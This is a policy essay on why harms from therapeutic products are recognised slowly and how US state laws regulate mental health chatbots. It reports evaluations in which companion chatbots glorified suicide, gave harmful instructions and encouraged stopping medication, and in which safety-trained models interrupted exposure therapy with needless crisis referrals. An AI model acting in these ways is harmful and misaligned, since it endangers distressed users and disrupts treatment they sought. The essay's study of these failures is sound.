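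Industry money helped protect leaded gasoline and contributed to the delays over soothing syrup and ephedra. One way to separate the effects of framing from those of money is to check when officials knew about the harm. A therapeutic framing can hide a harm from them, but once they have publicly described it, something else must explain any further delay in recognizing it. By this test, framing could account for at most three and a half years of the ten-year delay over ephedra. It explains almost none of the delay over teenage vaping, although the FDA did postpone a deadline because vaping might help smokers. It could account for much of the two-decade delay over tranquilizers, because doctors kept mistaking withdrawal for illness.

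Weak science is harder to treat as a separate cause. If researchers were slow to test ordinary tranquilizer patients for withdrawal because they trusted the drugs, the therapeutic framing helped keep the science weak.

### Thalidomide in West Germany and the United States

Medical status brings trials and a duty to report harm, which might speed up recognition. With thalidomide, the result depended on whether the law required anyone to check the drug.

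Chemie Grünenthal launched the sedative thalidomide in West Germany in 1957, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. The company had developed it as a safer alternative to barbiturates, and it was available without a prescription. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that advertisements called it completely safe until it was banned in November 1961. By then it had harmed about 5,000 West German children, many of whom died young. People trusted thalidomide because everyone regarded it as a medicine, but it received little scrutiny because West Germany had no effective drug law.

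Before selling the drug in the United States, the manufacturer Merrell had to give the FDA evidence that it was safe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her recalling that her supervisors thought an application for sleeping pills would be "a very easy one". If the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the drug would go on sale automatically. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Kelsey found that the company had submitted too few reports, and that most were doctors' testimonials rather than proper studies.

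A British doctor, Leslie Florence, then described patients whose feet and hands tingled after they had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* notes that these symptoms subsided when the patients stopped taking the drug. By the FDA's own account, Kelsey kept refusing approval despite constant pressure from the company.

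Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide without knowing about the birth defects, because Merrell had not shown that the drug was safe. That requirement can block a drug even when nobody has thought of the harm it might cause. It did not keep thalidomide from all patients, since Merrell had already sent doctors millions of tablets "for research purposes". A company selling a chatbot for wellness or entertainment does not have to show that it is safe first.

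### The 2004 warning on antidepressants

Kelsey kept a drug off the market, so her case is weak evidence of how quickly a medical system notices harm after sale. Antidepressants are a better test. Depressed teenagers often think about suicide anyway, so a doctor would naturally blame the depression when a patient on Prozac became suicidal. Doctors published a small series of such cases in young people in 1991, but case reports could not show whether the drug was responsible.

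Trials with a placebo group could separate the effects of the drug from those of the illness. The FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* describes a combined analysis of 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. Suicidal thoughts or behavior occurred in 4% of those on an antidepressant and 2% of those on placebo, and nobody died by suicide. At these rates, a doctor who blamed the illness for every case among patients on the drug would have been right half the time. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning for antidepressants.

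*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) explains that companies had held much of this evidence without publishing it. British regulators advised against paroxetine (Paxil) for under-18s in 2003. The FDA then commissioned suicide experts at Columbia University, who reclassified the reported events without knowing which patients had taken a drug.

Questionnaires alone would have missed the increase in suicide-related events in the manufacturer's trials of paroxetine in young people. These events occurred in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% of those on placebo, but the questions about suicide on the depression scales showed no difference between the groups. Most chatbot trials rely on similar questionnaires.

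Medical status helped a great deal once regulators were worried, because they could demand unpublished data from trials that already had placebo groups. But recognition was still slow. The boxed warning came 13 years after the first cases.

### Can a conversation do harm?

A chatbot offers conversation, which people may not think needs safety testing. When Cooper and colleagues began their interviews, health policy experts were confused about why anyone wanted their views on chatbots. One found it hard to believe that the public would see harm from a chatbot the way it sees harm from a medicine.

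Psychological debriefing is good evidence that talking can do harm. Counselors offered it widely in the 1980s and 1990s to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* reports a trial at an Oxford hospital with 106 people injured in road accidents. Researchers randomly assigned them to either no session or a one-hour session, mostly within two days of the accident, in which they reviewed what had happened and expressed their feelings about it.

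Three years later, the debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more difficulty with everyday life. Patients who were highly distressed at the start generally recovered without debriefing, but still had symptoms if they had been debriefed. The researchers could follow up only 61 of the 106 patients, so this last result is based on only about 17 people. The debriefed group had worse limb injuries, but adjusting for this did not remove the differences between the groups.

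Other trials point in a similar direction:

- Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, found PTSD in 26% of debriefed patients and 9% of the others after 13 months. But the debriefed patients had started with worse burns and more symptoms.
- In *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, a trial of 236 survivors, debriefing made no overall difference to PTSD symptoms. Among people who were very agitated at the start, those who had an emotional debriefing had more symptoms at six weeks than those who had none.
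- Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, reviewed 15 trials, most of them poor. They found no benefit and some suggestion of harm, and concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

The results are not all negative. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, an analysis of debriefing after trauma at work, includes four controlled studies that found a significant benefit and one that found significant harm. Overall, the analysis found no consistent benefit.

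Counselors had used debriefing for more than a decade before researchers reported signs of harm in a randomized trial. Most people feel better in the weeks after a trauma, so a counselor would have seen many clients improve and could easily have credited the session. No drug company was promoting debriefing, which makes industry money a less convincing explanation for the delay. The case fits the idea that people are slow to suspect harm from something they regard as help.

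Debriefing is still an imperfect model for chatbots. It was usually a single session soon after a traumatic event, and some employers made it compulsory, whereas people choose to use a chatbot and can stop. The closest parallel would be a chatbot that urged someone to relive a recent trauma.

### Mindfulness lessons for 8,376 students

School mindfulness lessons are another close comparison, since many mental health apps teach the same exercises. Small studies had suggested that the lessons helped. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports on MYRIAD, a much larger trial with 8,376 students, mostly aged 11 to 14, at 84 British schools. Some schools taught ten mindfulness lessons, while the others kept their usual social and emotional teaching.

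After a year, the lessons had made no detectable difference to students' risk of depression, their well-being, or their social and emotional functioning. The effect sizes were 0.02 or less, and the trial was large enough to show that an effect above 0.07 was unlikely.

The mindfulness students did slightly worse on five of the 28 secondary outcomes. They reported more hyperactivity and inattention and, just after the course, more panic symptoms and weaker mindfulness skills. Chance alone would produce one or two differences among 28 outcomes, and more here because researchers measured them twice. But about half of chance differences should favor the mindfulness group, and all five went against it. The differences were also tiny. For example, the gap in hyperactivity was 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

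Kuyken and colleagues advised pausing before more schools adopted such mindfulness lessons. Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* that the small negative effects had disappeared after two years, although only 42% of students in the trial's larger cohort took part in the follow-up. They concluded that the lessons, as delivered in the trial, were not appropriate for 11- to 14-year-olds. They also cite a review in which about 9% of school trials of mindfulness or CBT reported at least one negative outcome, usually in a particular group of students.

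MYRIAD had more than eight times as many participants as the Kai trial, and the possible harms in MYRIAD were still hard to distinguish from chance. If a chatbot made its users very slightly more anxious, every trial so far could easily have missed it. The effect would matter only if it lasted or was much larger in some users.

Researchers have also neglected harm in programs that people deliver. Sweetmore, Singleton and colleagues (2026), in *Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people*, reviewed 22 studies and found limited monitoring of harm. In one trial, whose participants were mostly adults, family doctors received guidelines and a letter inviting patients to an appointment after self-harm. The intervention did not reduce repeated self-harm overall, and seemed to make it more likely among people who had harmed themselves for the first time.

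### What is new about chatbots?

Four features of chatbots could change how long recognition takes:

- Stored transcripts shorten the lag when the harm is visible in the conversation. M'Nutt had to question a mother to discover what her baby had swallowed, whereas a bereaved family can read what a chatbot wrote. Transcripts help less when only a comparison group would reveal the harm, and companies control most of them.
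- Constant product changes lengthen the lag. Valium tablets contained the same drug for decades, but OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o by the time Kuta and colleagues published their trial of it. A company can answer almost any bad result by saying that it has since fixed the problem.
- General-purpose use probably lengthens the lag. ChatGPT's users are not a defined group of patients, no health agency is clearly responsible for them, and a doctor may not think to ask about it. On the other hand, a product with hundreds of millions of users will produce noticeable numbers of even very rare harms.
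- Rapid press attention shortens the lag for dramatic harms. Reporters were exposing chatbots with false medical credentials in 2025, a year before Pennsylvania sued. But the press can also spread a mistaken explanation, as happened with the lung injuries of 2019, and delayed care is unlikely to make the news.

Overall, recognition will probably be faster than in the past for crises but could be just as slow for gradual harms.

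### The cost of excessive caution

A warning can also do harm if it drives people away from something that helps them. The FDA wanted its antidepressant warnings to make doctors watch young patients more closely. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings, 11 of which met their standards for research design (*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, 2024). The only one of the 11 that measured monitoring found no evidence that it increased. Several found that young people received less mental health care, and that poisonings with psychiatric drugs and deaths by suicide then rose markedly.

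Four years earlier, Spielmans and colleagues thought the evidence against the warning was weak. An influential 2007 study had attributed a rise in youth suicides in 2004 to the boxed warning, but the FDA issued the warning only that October, and the suicide rate barely changed in 2005. However, the FDA's first advisories came in 2003, so concern about the drugs could have had an earlier effect. In another study, antidepressant use changed by less than one percentage point, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were used as a sign of suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues considered this measure unreliable, and the 2024 review also relies on it.

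The argument over antidepressants and suicide continues. Dawson and Pies (2026) conclude in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that antidepressants do not increase completed suicides among young people and seem to protect adults. This is compatible with the FDA's analysis, which found more suicidal thoughts and behavior but no deaths. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new safety information for patients in October 2026, 23 years after its advice on paroxetine.

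Even if the drugs caused harm, the warning could still have made things worse. Suppose a warning leads 1,000 depressed teenagers to go without an antidepressant. By the FDA's figures, about 20 of them would avoid an episode of suicidal thinking or behavior in the first few months. If untreated depression later causes more than 20 such episodes, the warning has done more harm than good by that measure. Trials lasting up to four months cannot show whether untreated depression will cause that many.

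Nobody can yet do this calculation for chatbots, because the rate of serious harm is unknown. Their average benefit over no treatment is modest but probably real, at least for a few weeks. Anyone who restricts chatbots should also find out what users turn to instead. Some might see a therapist, but someone who switched from Ash to ChatGPT might be no safer, and someone who gave up both might have nobody to talk to at night.

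## What must these products be designed to do, and does it work?

The FDA classifies a chatbot mainly by what its maker promises, so a company can avoid review by promising less. The newest state laws depend more on what the chatbot can do. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers any AI that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some voice assistants, but not wellness apps (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. The law would cover Tansy, the imaginary chatbot, whether its maker called it a therapist, a wellness coach or a game.

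Twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The table groups the main duties by purpose.

| Purpose | Example of a duty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is an AI | Tell users at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human | New York's 2025 companion law |
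| Responding to a crisis | Refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and publish the protocol for doing so | California's SB 243 |
| Encouraging breaks | Remind known minors to take a break every three hours | SB 243, until the end of 2026 |
| Protecting minors | Determine each user's age, or give everyone a child's protections | California's Adam's Law (2026) |
| Preventing false credentials | Do not imply that the chatbot holds a health care license | California |
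| Limiting features that prolong use | Turn off push notifications for children | Adam's Law |
| Letting outsiders check | Submit to independent audits, and report the yearly number of crisis referrals | Adam's Law and SB 243 |

Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) points out that these laws go further than SB 243 on features that prolong use.

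Federal policy could weaken some of these duties. A December 2025 executive order told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception would conflict with state laws that make companies alter an AI's truthful output, and the agency proposed a statement on this in 2026. A required notice that the user is talking to an AI should be fairly safe from a challenge on these grounds, because it only adds a true sentence. A rule against discussing treatment with a child is more open to challenge, because it could block an accurate answer.

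### Notices and credentials

States differ on when a chatbot must identify itself as an AI. New York requires the notice for every user of a companion chatbot. Utah's 2025 law requires it from mental health chatbots before first use, after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. SB 243 requires it if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human and, until the end of 2026, for any user the company knows is a minor.

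A notice that a chatbot is not a person can correct only users who think it is one. Most people who open Replika or ChatGPT presumably know that they are using software, and some confide in it for that reason. Warnings about what a chatbot cannot do seem more useful. In the experiment on 768 students, a warning that the chatbot was no substitute for therapy raised their stated intention to seek professional help. But the chatbot was imaginary, so the result is weak evidence of how a warning would affect someone who has used a real one every night for months.

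A digital health professor interviewed by Cooper and colleagues doubted that labels would change much. The professor said that people eat Oreos with the nutrition label in front of them, and that someone who felt better after using ChatGPT yesterday will probably use it again today.

Repeated notices might even do harm. A lonely person describing the worst day of her life could take "I am not a human" as a rejection. This is a guess, but a company could test it cheaply by randomly varying the notice's timing and wording, then asking users the next day how they felt.

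Bans on false credentials are easier to check, since anyone can ask a chatbot whether it has a license. However, these bans don't cover the advice the chatbot gives. A character called "Therapist" that never mentions a license might comply with such a ban and still respond terribly to a suicidal user.

### A simulated suicidal crisis

Crisis protocols usually depend on software that screens each message for signs of danger. In one system reviewed by Olisaeloka and colleagues, a message about suicide or self-harm bypassed ChatGPT, and the user received a prewritten reply with details of crisis lines. Another deliberately flagged too many messages and passed them to people for review. But most referral protocols in the review were underdeveloped, and some chatbots missed suicidal thoughts.

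The most detailed comparison of products on sale comes from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play six people in distress, including two teenagers and an elderly widow. The model played each person at two stages of a crisis: thinking about suicide without a plan (ideation) and planning it. The researchers ran ten 20-turn conversations for each person at each stage on each of eight chatbots, 960 in total.

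Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care. One reply could receive several flags. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five flags.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
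| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, so comparing them comes close to testing how a therapeutic framing affects a chatbot's behavior. The therapist was no safer than the bully, and with 120 conversations per character, its slightly higher rate could easily be due to chance.

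The companion products also did worse as conversations moved from suicidal ideation to planning. Replika averaged 6 flags per conversation at the first stage and 18 at the second. At the planning stage, 71% of conversations with companion products included at least one reply that glorified or normalized suicide, moved the user closer to acting, or gave harmful instructions. GPT-5.5 improved between the two stages, from 3.0 flags per conversation to 1.3.

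A chatbot can detect danger and still be unsafe. Grok recognized the risk in 85% of conversations, yet had five or more flags in 82.5%. A law that requires companies to detect suicidal users and show them a phone number could leave much of the problem unsolved, because the conversation continues after the number appears.

At the ideation stage, coverage of crisis referrals, such as a phone number to call, was 5.4% for the companion products and 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. Some products on sale gave much safer responses than others, so such responses are technically possible. The test can't establish that California's SB 243, which already required such referrals, has failed, because it was designed around users in Singapore, where companies may behave differently. The transcripts might also have missed a notice that an app displays outside the chat.

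Two other limitations make the exact figures less certain. Six outside experts approved the definitions of harmful behavior, but they did not check the judge's decisions on the transcripts. The judge and GPT-5.5 come from the same company. Still, the gap between the best and worst products is so large that moderate errors by the judge would probably not remove it.

### How many alarms would be false?

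A crisis protocol has to work across a huge number of users, very few of whom are in danger. If Tansy had a million weekly users, and OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for ChatGPT applied to them, 1,500 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 1,350 correct alarms and 9,985 false ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

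A false alarm may be acceptable if it only shows the user a link to a crisis line, because an unnecessary link does the user little harm. One sent to a teenager's parents is more serious, particularly if the teenager had been writing about conflict at home.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported that Adam's Law would require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company faced with a credible and imminent threat can alert a parent whose account is connected to the child's, offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. The company can therefore avoid many false alarms to parents, but it could also respond to 50 separate mentions of suicide with a crisis link each time and tell the parents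 only after a serious injury.

### Can safety training interrupt therapy?

A referral can also come at the wrong moment. BN, Sherrill and colleagues argue in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) that the habits companies train into their models to keep users safe can undermine established treatments. Their main example is prolonged exposure, a PTSD therapy in which the patient deliberately relives a traumatic memory. The distress is part of the treatment, because she learns that she can bear it. If the therapist keeps telling her she is safe and should look around the room, she may learn to avoid the memory instead.

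The researchers gave four models 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions, and three other models scored the replies from 0 to 1. Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress, but many were poor therapy. In the 175 moments the researchers classed as close to a crisis, therapeutic appropriateness averaged 0.90 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 0.61 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.48 for GPT-OSS-20B.

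The models' most common fault was interrupting the memory with calming exercises. In one case, a patient recalled being held hostage, and Gemini advised following the instructions of the authorities on the scene. Judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during the recall exercise.

The worst scores, which the paper calls a "crisis cliff", deserve little weight because they come from only six moments classed as imminent risk. At least one of these was the hostage memory, in which nobody was in present danger. The paper also gives two different scores for Sonnet at this level, 0.72 and 0.33.

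A second experiment used 146 cognitive behavioral therapy exercises, in which the client learns to challenge an unhelpful thought. All four models did well. The researchers then added distress to 29 exercises, for example by having the client mention thoughts of self-harm. Judges now found safety insertions in 31% of Sonnet's results, and GPT-OSS often left the exercise unfinished. Qwen and Gemini continued almost exactly as before, and BN and colleagues rated them "robust".

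That rating is debatable. SB 243 requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the researchers had told the models to mention crisis resources only if the danger was imminent. A company that gave its companion chatbot the same instruction could break California law unless the app made the referral another way. Sonnet usually acknowledged the distress, completed the exercise and checked on the client's safety at the end, much as many therapists probably would.

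The models' ranking also differs between the two experiments, although BN and colleagues describe it as identical. Sonnet came first in exposure therapy and third in the altered CBT exercises. The four finished models they compared also differ in size, training and maker. To show that safety training causes the problem, they would need to compare the same model with and without that training.

Their point about exposure therapy is still persuasive. Calming a patient can be a mistake when a therapist is guiding her through a memory, but it may be the right response to someone alone at night who starts describing an assault. A chatbot often cannot tell which situation it is in. One partial solution is to show the crisis line in a separate part of the screen, so that the exercise can continue. Another is to offer exposure therapy only when a clinician has set it up.

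### Time limits and other rules for children

SB 243's break reminder appears after three hours of continuous use. Very few people will see it, judging by the phone data from young Americans, in which only a small minority used generative AI apps for more than 40 minutes a day. The reminder might reach the few people at greatest risk, but someone who chats for two hours before dinner and two hours after could miss it every day.

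Adam's Law replaces the reminder with much stricter rules. It takes its name from Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death, and OpenAI supported it. From July 2027, a company that allows children to use its chatbot must by default:

- end a continuous session after one hour, and limit total use to two hours a day;
- stop the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations, with some exceptions for safety and for older teenagers;
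- turn off push notifications.

Only a parent can change these settings. The law also lists 14 behaviors that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, including excessive flattery, simulated romance and discouraging a child from taking breaks.

The case for time limits is weaker than it looks. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, people who used ChatGPT for longer tended to be lonelier at the end, but they had chosen how long to use it, so the extra use may not have caused the loneliness. A time limit also cannot prevent harm that happens quickly. The conversations in Liao and colleagues' test were only 20 turns long. In the advocacy groups' test of Therapist 1 on Character.AI, the plan for coming off Prozac came after about 97 messages, which someone typing quickly could send within an hour.

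Limiting memory and notifications may do more to stop a child from returning out of habit. But the limit on notifications has a loophole if companies can replace push notifications with emails such as "Therapy bot sent you a message".

California also seems to have left a six-month gap in its rules for minors. The old rules end on January 1, 2027, but most of their replacements do not start until July 1. Between those dates, SB 243 will no longer require break reminders for children, and Adam's Law will not yet require time limits. Companies may keep the reminders anyway, since they already have them.

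These requirements depend on knowing which users are children. Adam's Law requires companies to use an age signal from the user's device where possible, and otherwise a stricter method. Eichen and Leong note that self-declared age, which Character.AI relied on heavily, would not be enough under proposed state regulations. A company that does not want to check ages can give every user the protections required for children.

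One of the 14 prohibited behaviors directly concerns therapeutic framing. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child, unless it was designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Companies that want to avoid FDA review will therefore have to avoid offering treatment to children in California. This may push companies to run proper trials, but until one wins authorization, some teenagers without a therapist will lose a tool that might have helped them.

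New York followed on October 28, 2026, with a law that bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors from January. Gluck told LaCasse that the categories are broadly worded and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. A company unsure of the line may make its chatbot cold and evasive, or exclude minors. Either could be a loss for teenagers who have nobody else to talk to, though it might also lead some of them to seek out a person.

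### What should a chatbot guarantee?

These laws list things a chatbot must not do, but none in the table requires it to help anyone. Cooper and colleagues' framework starts with the benefit. From their interviews and policy documents, they derived three requirements for responsible design:

1. State which benefit the product guarantees, and for whom.
2. Name its "active ingredient", meaning the proven mechanism that produces the benefit, and ensure that users actually receive it.
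3. Keep the risks in proportion to the guaranteed benefit.

They illustrate the first two with four analogies. An over-the-counter drug guarantees relief for a particular condition, while a nutritional supplement promises only general improvement. Both are fixed products. A chatbot is also a service, and a service can deliver a good treatment badly. A primary care provider must make sure the treatment works or refer the patient elsewhere. A yoga instructor teaches something that may well be good for you but doesn't guarantee a benefit.

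To satisfy this framework, the maker of Tansy would have to promise something more specific than to "support your mental health". It might guarantee CBT exercises for adults with mild anxiety, and a referral for anyone who gets worse. It would then have to show that people complete the exercises and that the referrals reach someone.

It is easier to name a therapy's active ingredient than to show that a product delivers it. Prolonged exposure is a proven treatment, but a model that keeps interrupting users as they recount a memory removes the part that is supposed to work. Limbic Care delivered a CBT course, but its users improved no more than people given the same course in a workbook. A company should therefore have to test the finished product as well as cite research on the therapy.

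The experts disagreed about whether benefits to many users could justify a severe risk to a few. Most of those in medicine, health policy and health technology were willing to accept such a risk if everyone received a warning. A psychiatric nurse practitioner gave the example of lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder, which causes a potentially fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Experts in ethics and human-centered design had strong reservations. One asked whether we should accept a boy's death because a product is fine for most people.

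The drug comparison also has a practical weakness, because the nurse can tell a patient the size of the risk and let the patient decide, but nobody can yet do that for a chatbot user. A warning would have to say that the product might cause serious harm at an unknown rate.

The experts also disagreed about products that resemble supplements. Some objected to an ineffective chatbot only if it harmed someone. Others argued that such a product was irresponsible simply because it was of limited use, and that something was bound to go wrong when regulation was light and evaluation relied mainly on users' feedback. The trial results give the second group some support, since free general-purpose chatbots may already provide a similar benefit.

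Clinicians were firmer about suicide. They called a proper risk assessment and a guaranteed referral "non-negotiable", and said asking about suicidal thoughts was not enough. SB 243 requires much less, since a company can comply by displaying a hotline number.

### Who would learn about a new harm?

A hotline link, a parental alert or a time limit may help the child who is using the chatbot at the time, but a regulator would not learn from any of them that several hundred other users had developed the same unexpected problem. The next table shows who receives the information the new laws generate.

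| Information | Starts | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly number of crisis referrals (California) | July 2027 | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes it |
| Reports of child safety incidents from third parties (California) | July 2027 | The company |
| Child safety audits (California) | Under Adam's Law | The company, and the attorney general on request and for cause |
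| Conversations linked to serious self-harm by a child (California) | July 2027 | The company, which must keep them for at least three years |
| Complaints about unsafe chatbots (New York) | Under the 2026 law | The attorney general |

The referral count will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 100,000 referrals one year and 150,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, it may have more users, or its software may have become more sensitive. The number of users would help distinguish these explanations, but SB 243 allows the report to include only the referral count and descriptions of the company's protocols.

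Earlier drafts of SB 243 and Adam's Law would have revealed more. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a July 2025 version of SB 243 required companies to count how often suicidal thoughts came up in conversation, including when the chatbot prompted them, and to undergo regular outside audits with public summaries. Technology trade groups opposed that version. An earlier version of Adam's Law had the attorney general collect complaints from the public and set up a process for qualified researchers, according to a California Legislature analysis. The official digest of the final act mentions neither, and the act instead has third parties report incidents to the company.

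The same analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide. If five families each complain to a different company, no company sees a pattern, but someone at an office that receives all five complaints might. New York's complaint portal could therefore shorten the recognition lag, at least for striking harms to young people, even though its staff will be looking for violations of the law and not for new medical problems.

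Audits are less likely to do so. An auditor under Adam's Law checks whether the company has followed the act, and anything the attorney general obtains stays confidential. The required risk assessment may find some harms before release, but it covers only reasonably foreseeable ones, and almost nobody foresaw the worst harm from thalidomide.

The rule on keeping conversations is more promising because a court or a parent may be able to see exactly what a chatbot wrote, even if the company has since replaced the model. But the company does not have to send the record to a health agency, whereas a device maker would have to report a death to the FDA.

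A better system would extend that reporting duty to any chatbot that many people use for emotional support, however its maker describes it. Each report would need to include the date, the chatbot's exact version, what happened, and what the user was like beforehand. The company would also have to disclose how many people used that version, because ten deaths among 10,000 users is a far higher rate than ten among 100 million.

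Such reports would mostly catch rare and dramatic harms. Detecting gradual harm requires a comparison group, so researchers would also need access to company data from updates released to some users before others. Because these conversations are so private, researchers could work on the company's own systems, with names removed. The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory called for more research on chatbots used for mental health, but none of the laws in the table requires a company to find out whether its users get better or worse.

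The largest remaining gap is in protection for adults. Nearly all the new design and auditing duties protect people under 18, while the trials and most of the therapy products are aimed at adults. A 40-year-old man who talks to Tansy for six months instead of seeing a doctor, and never mentions suicide, will not appear in any of these records.
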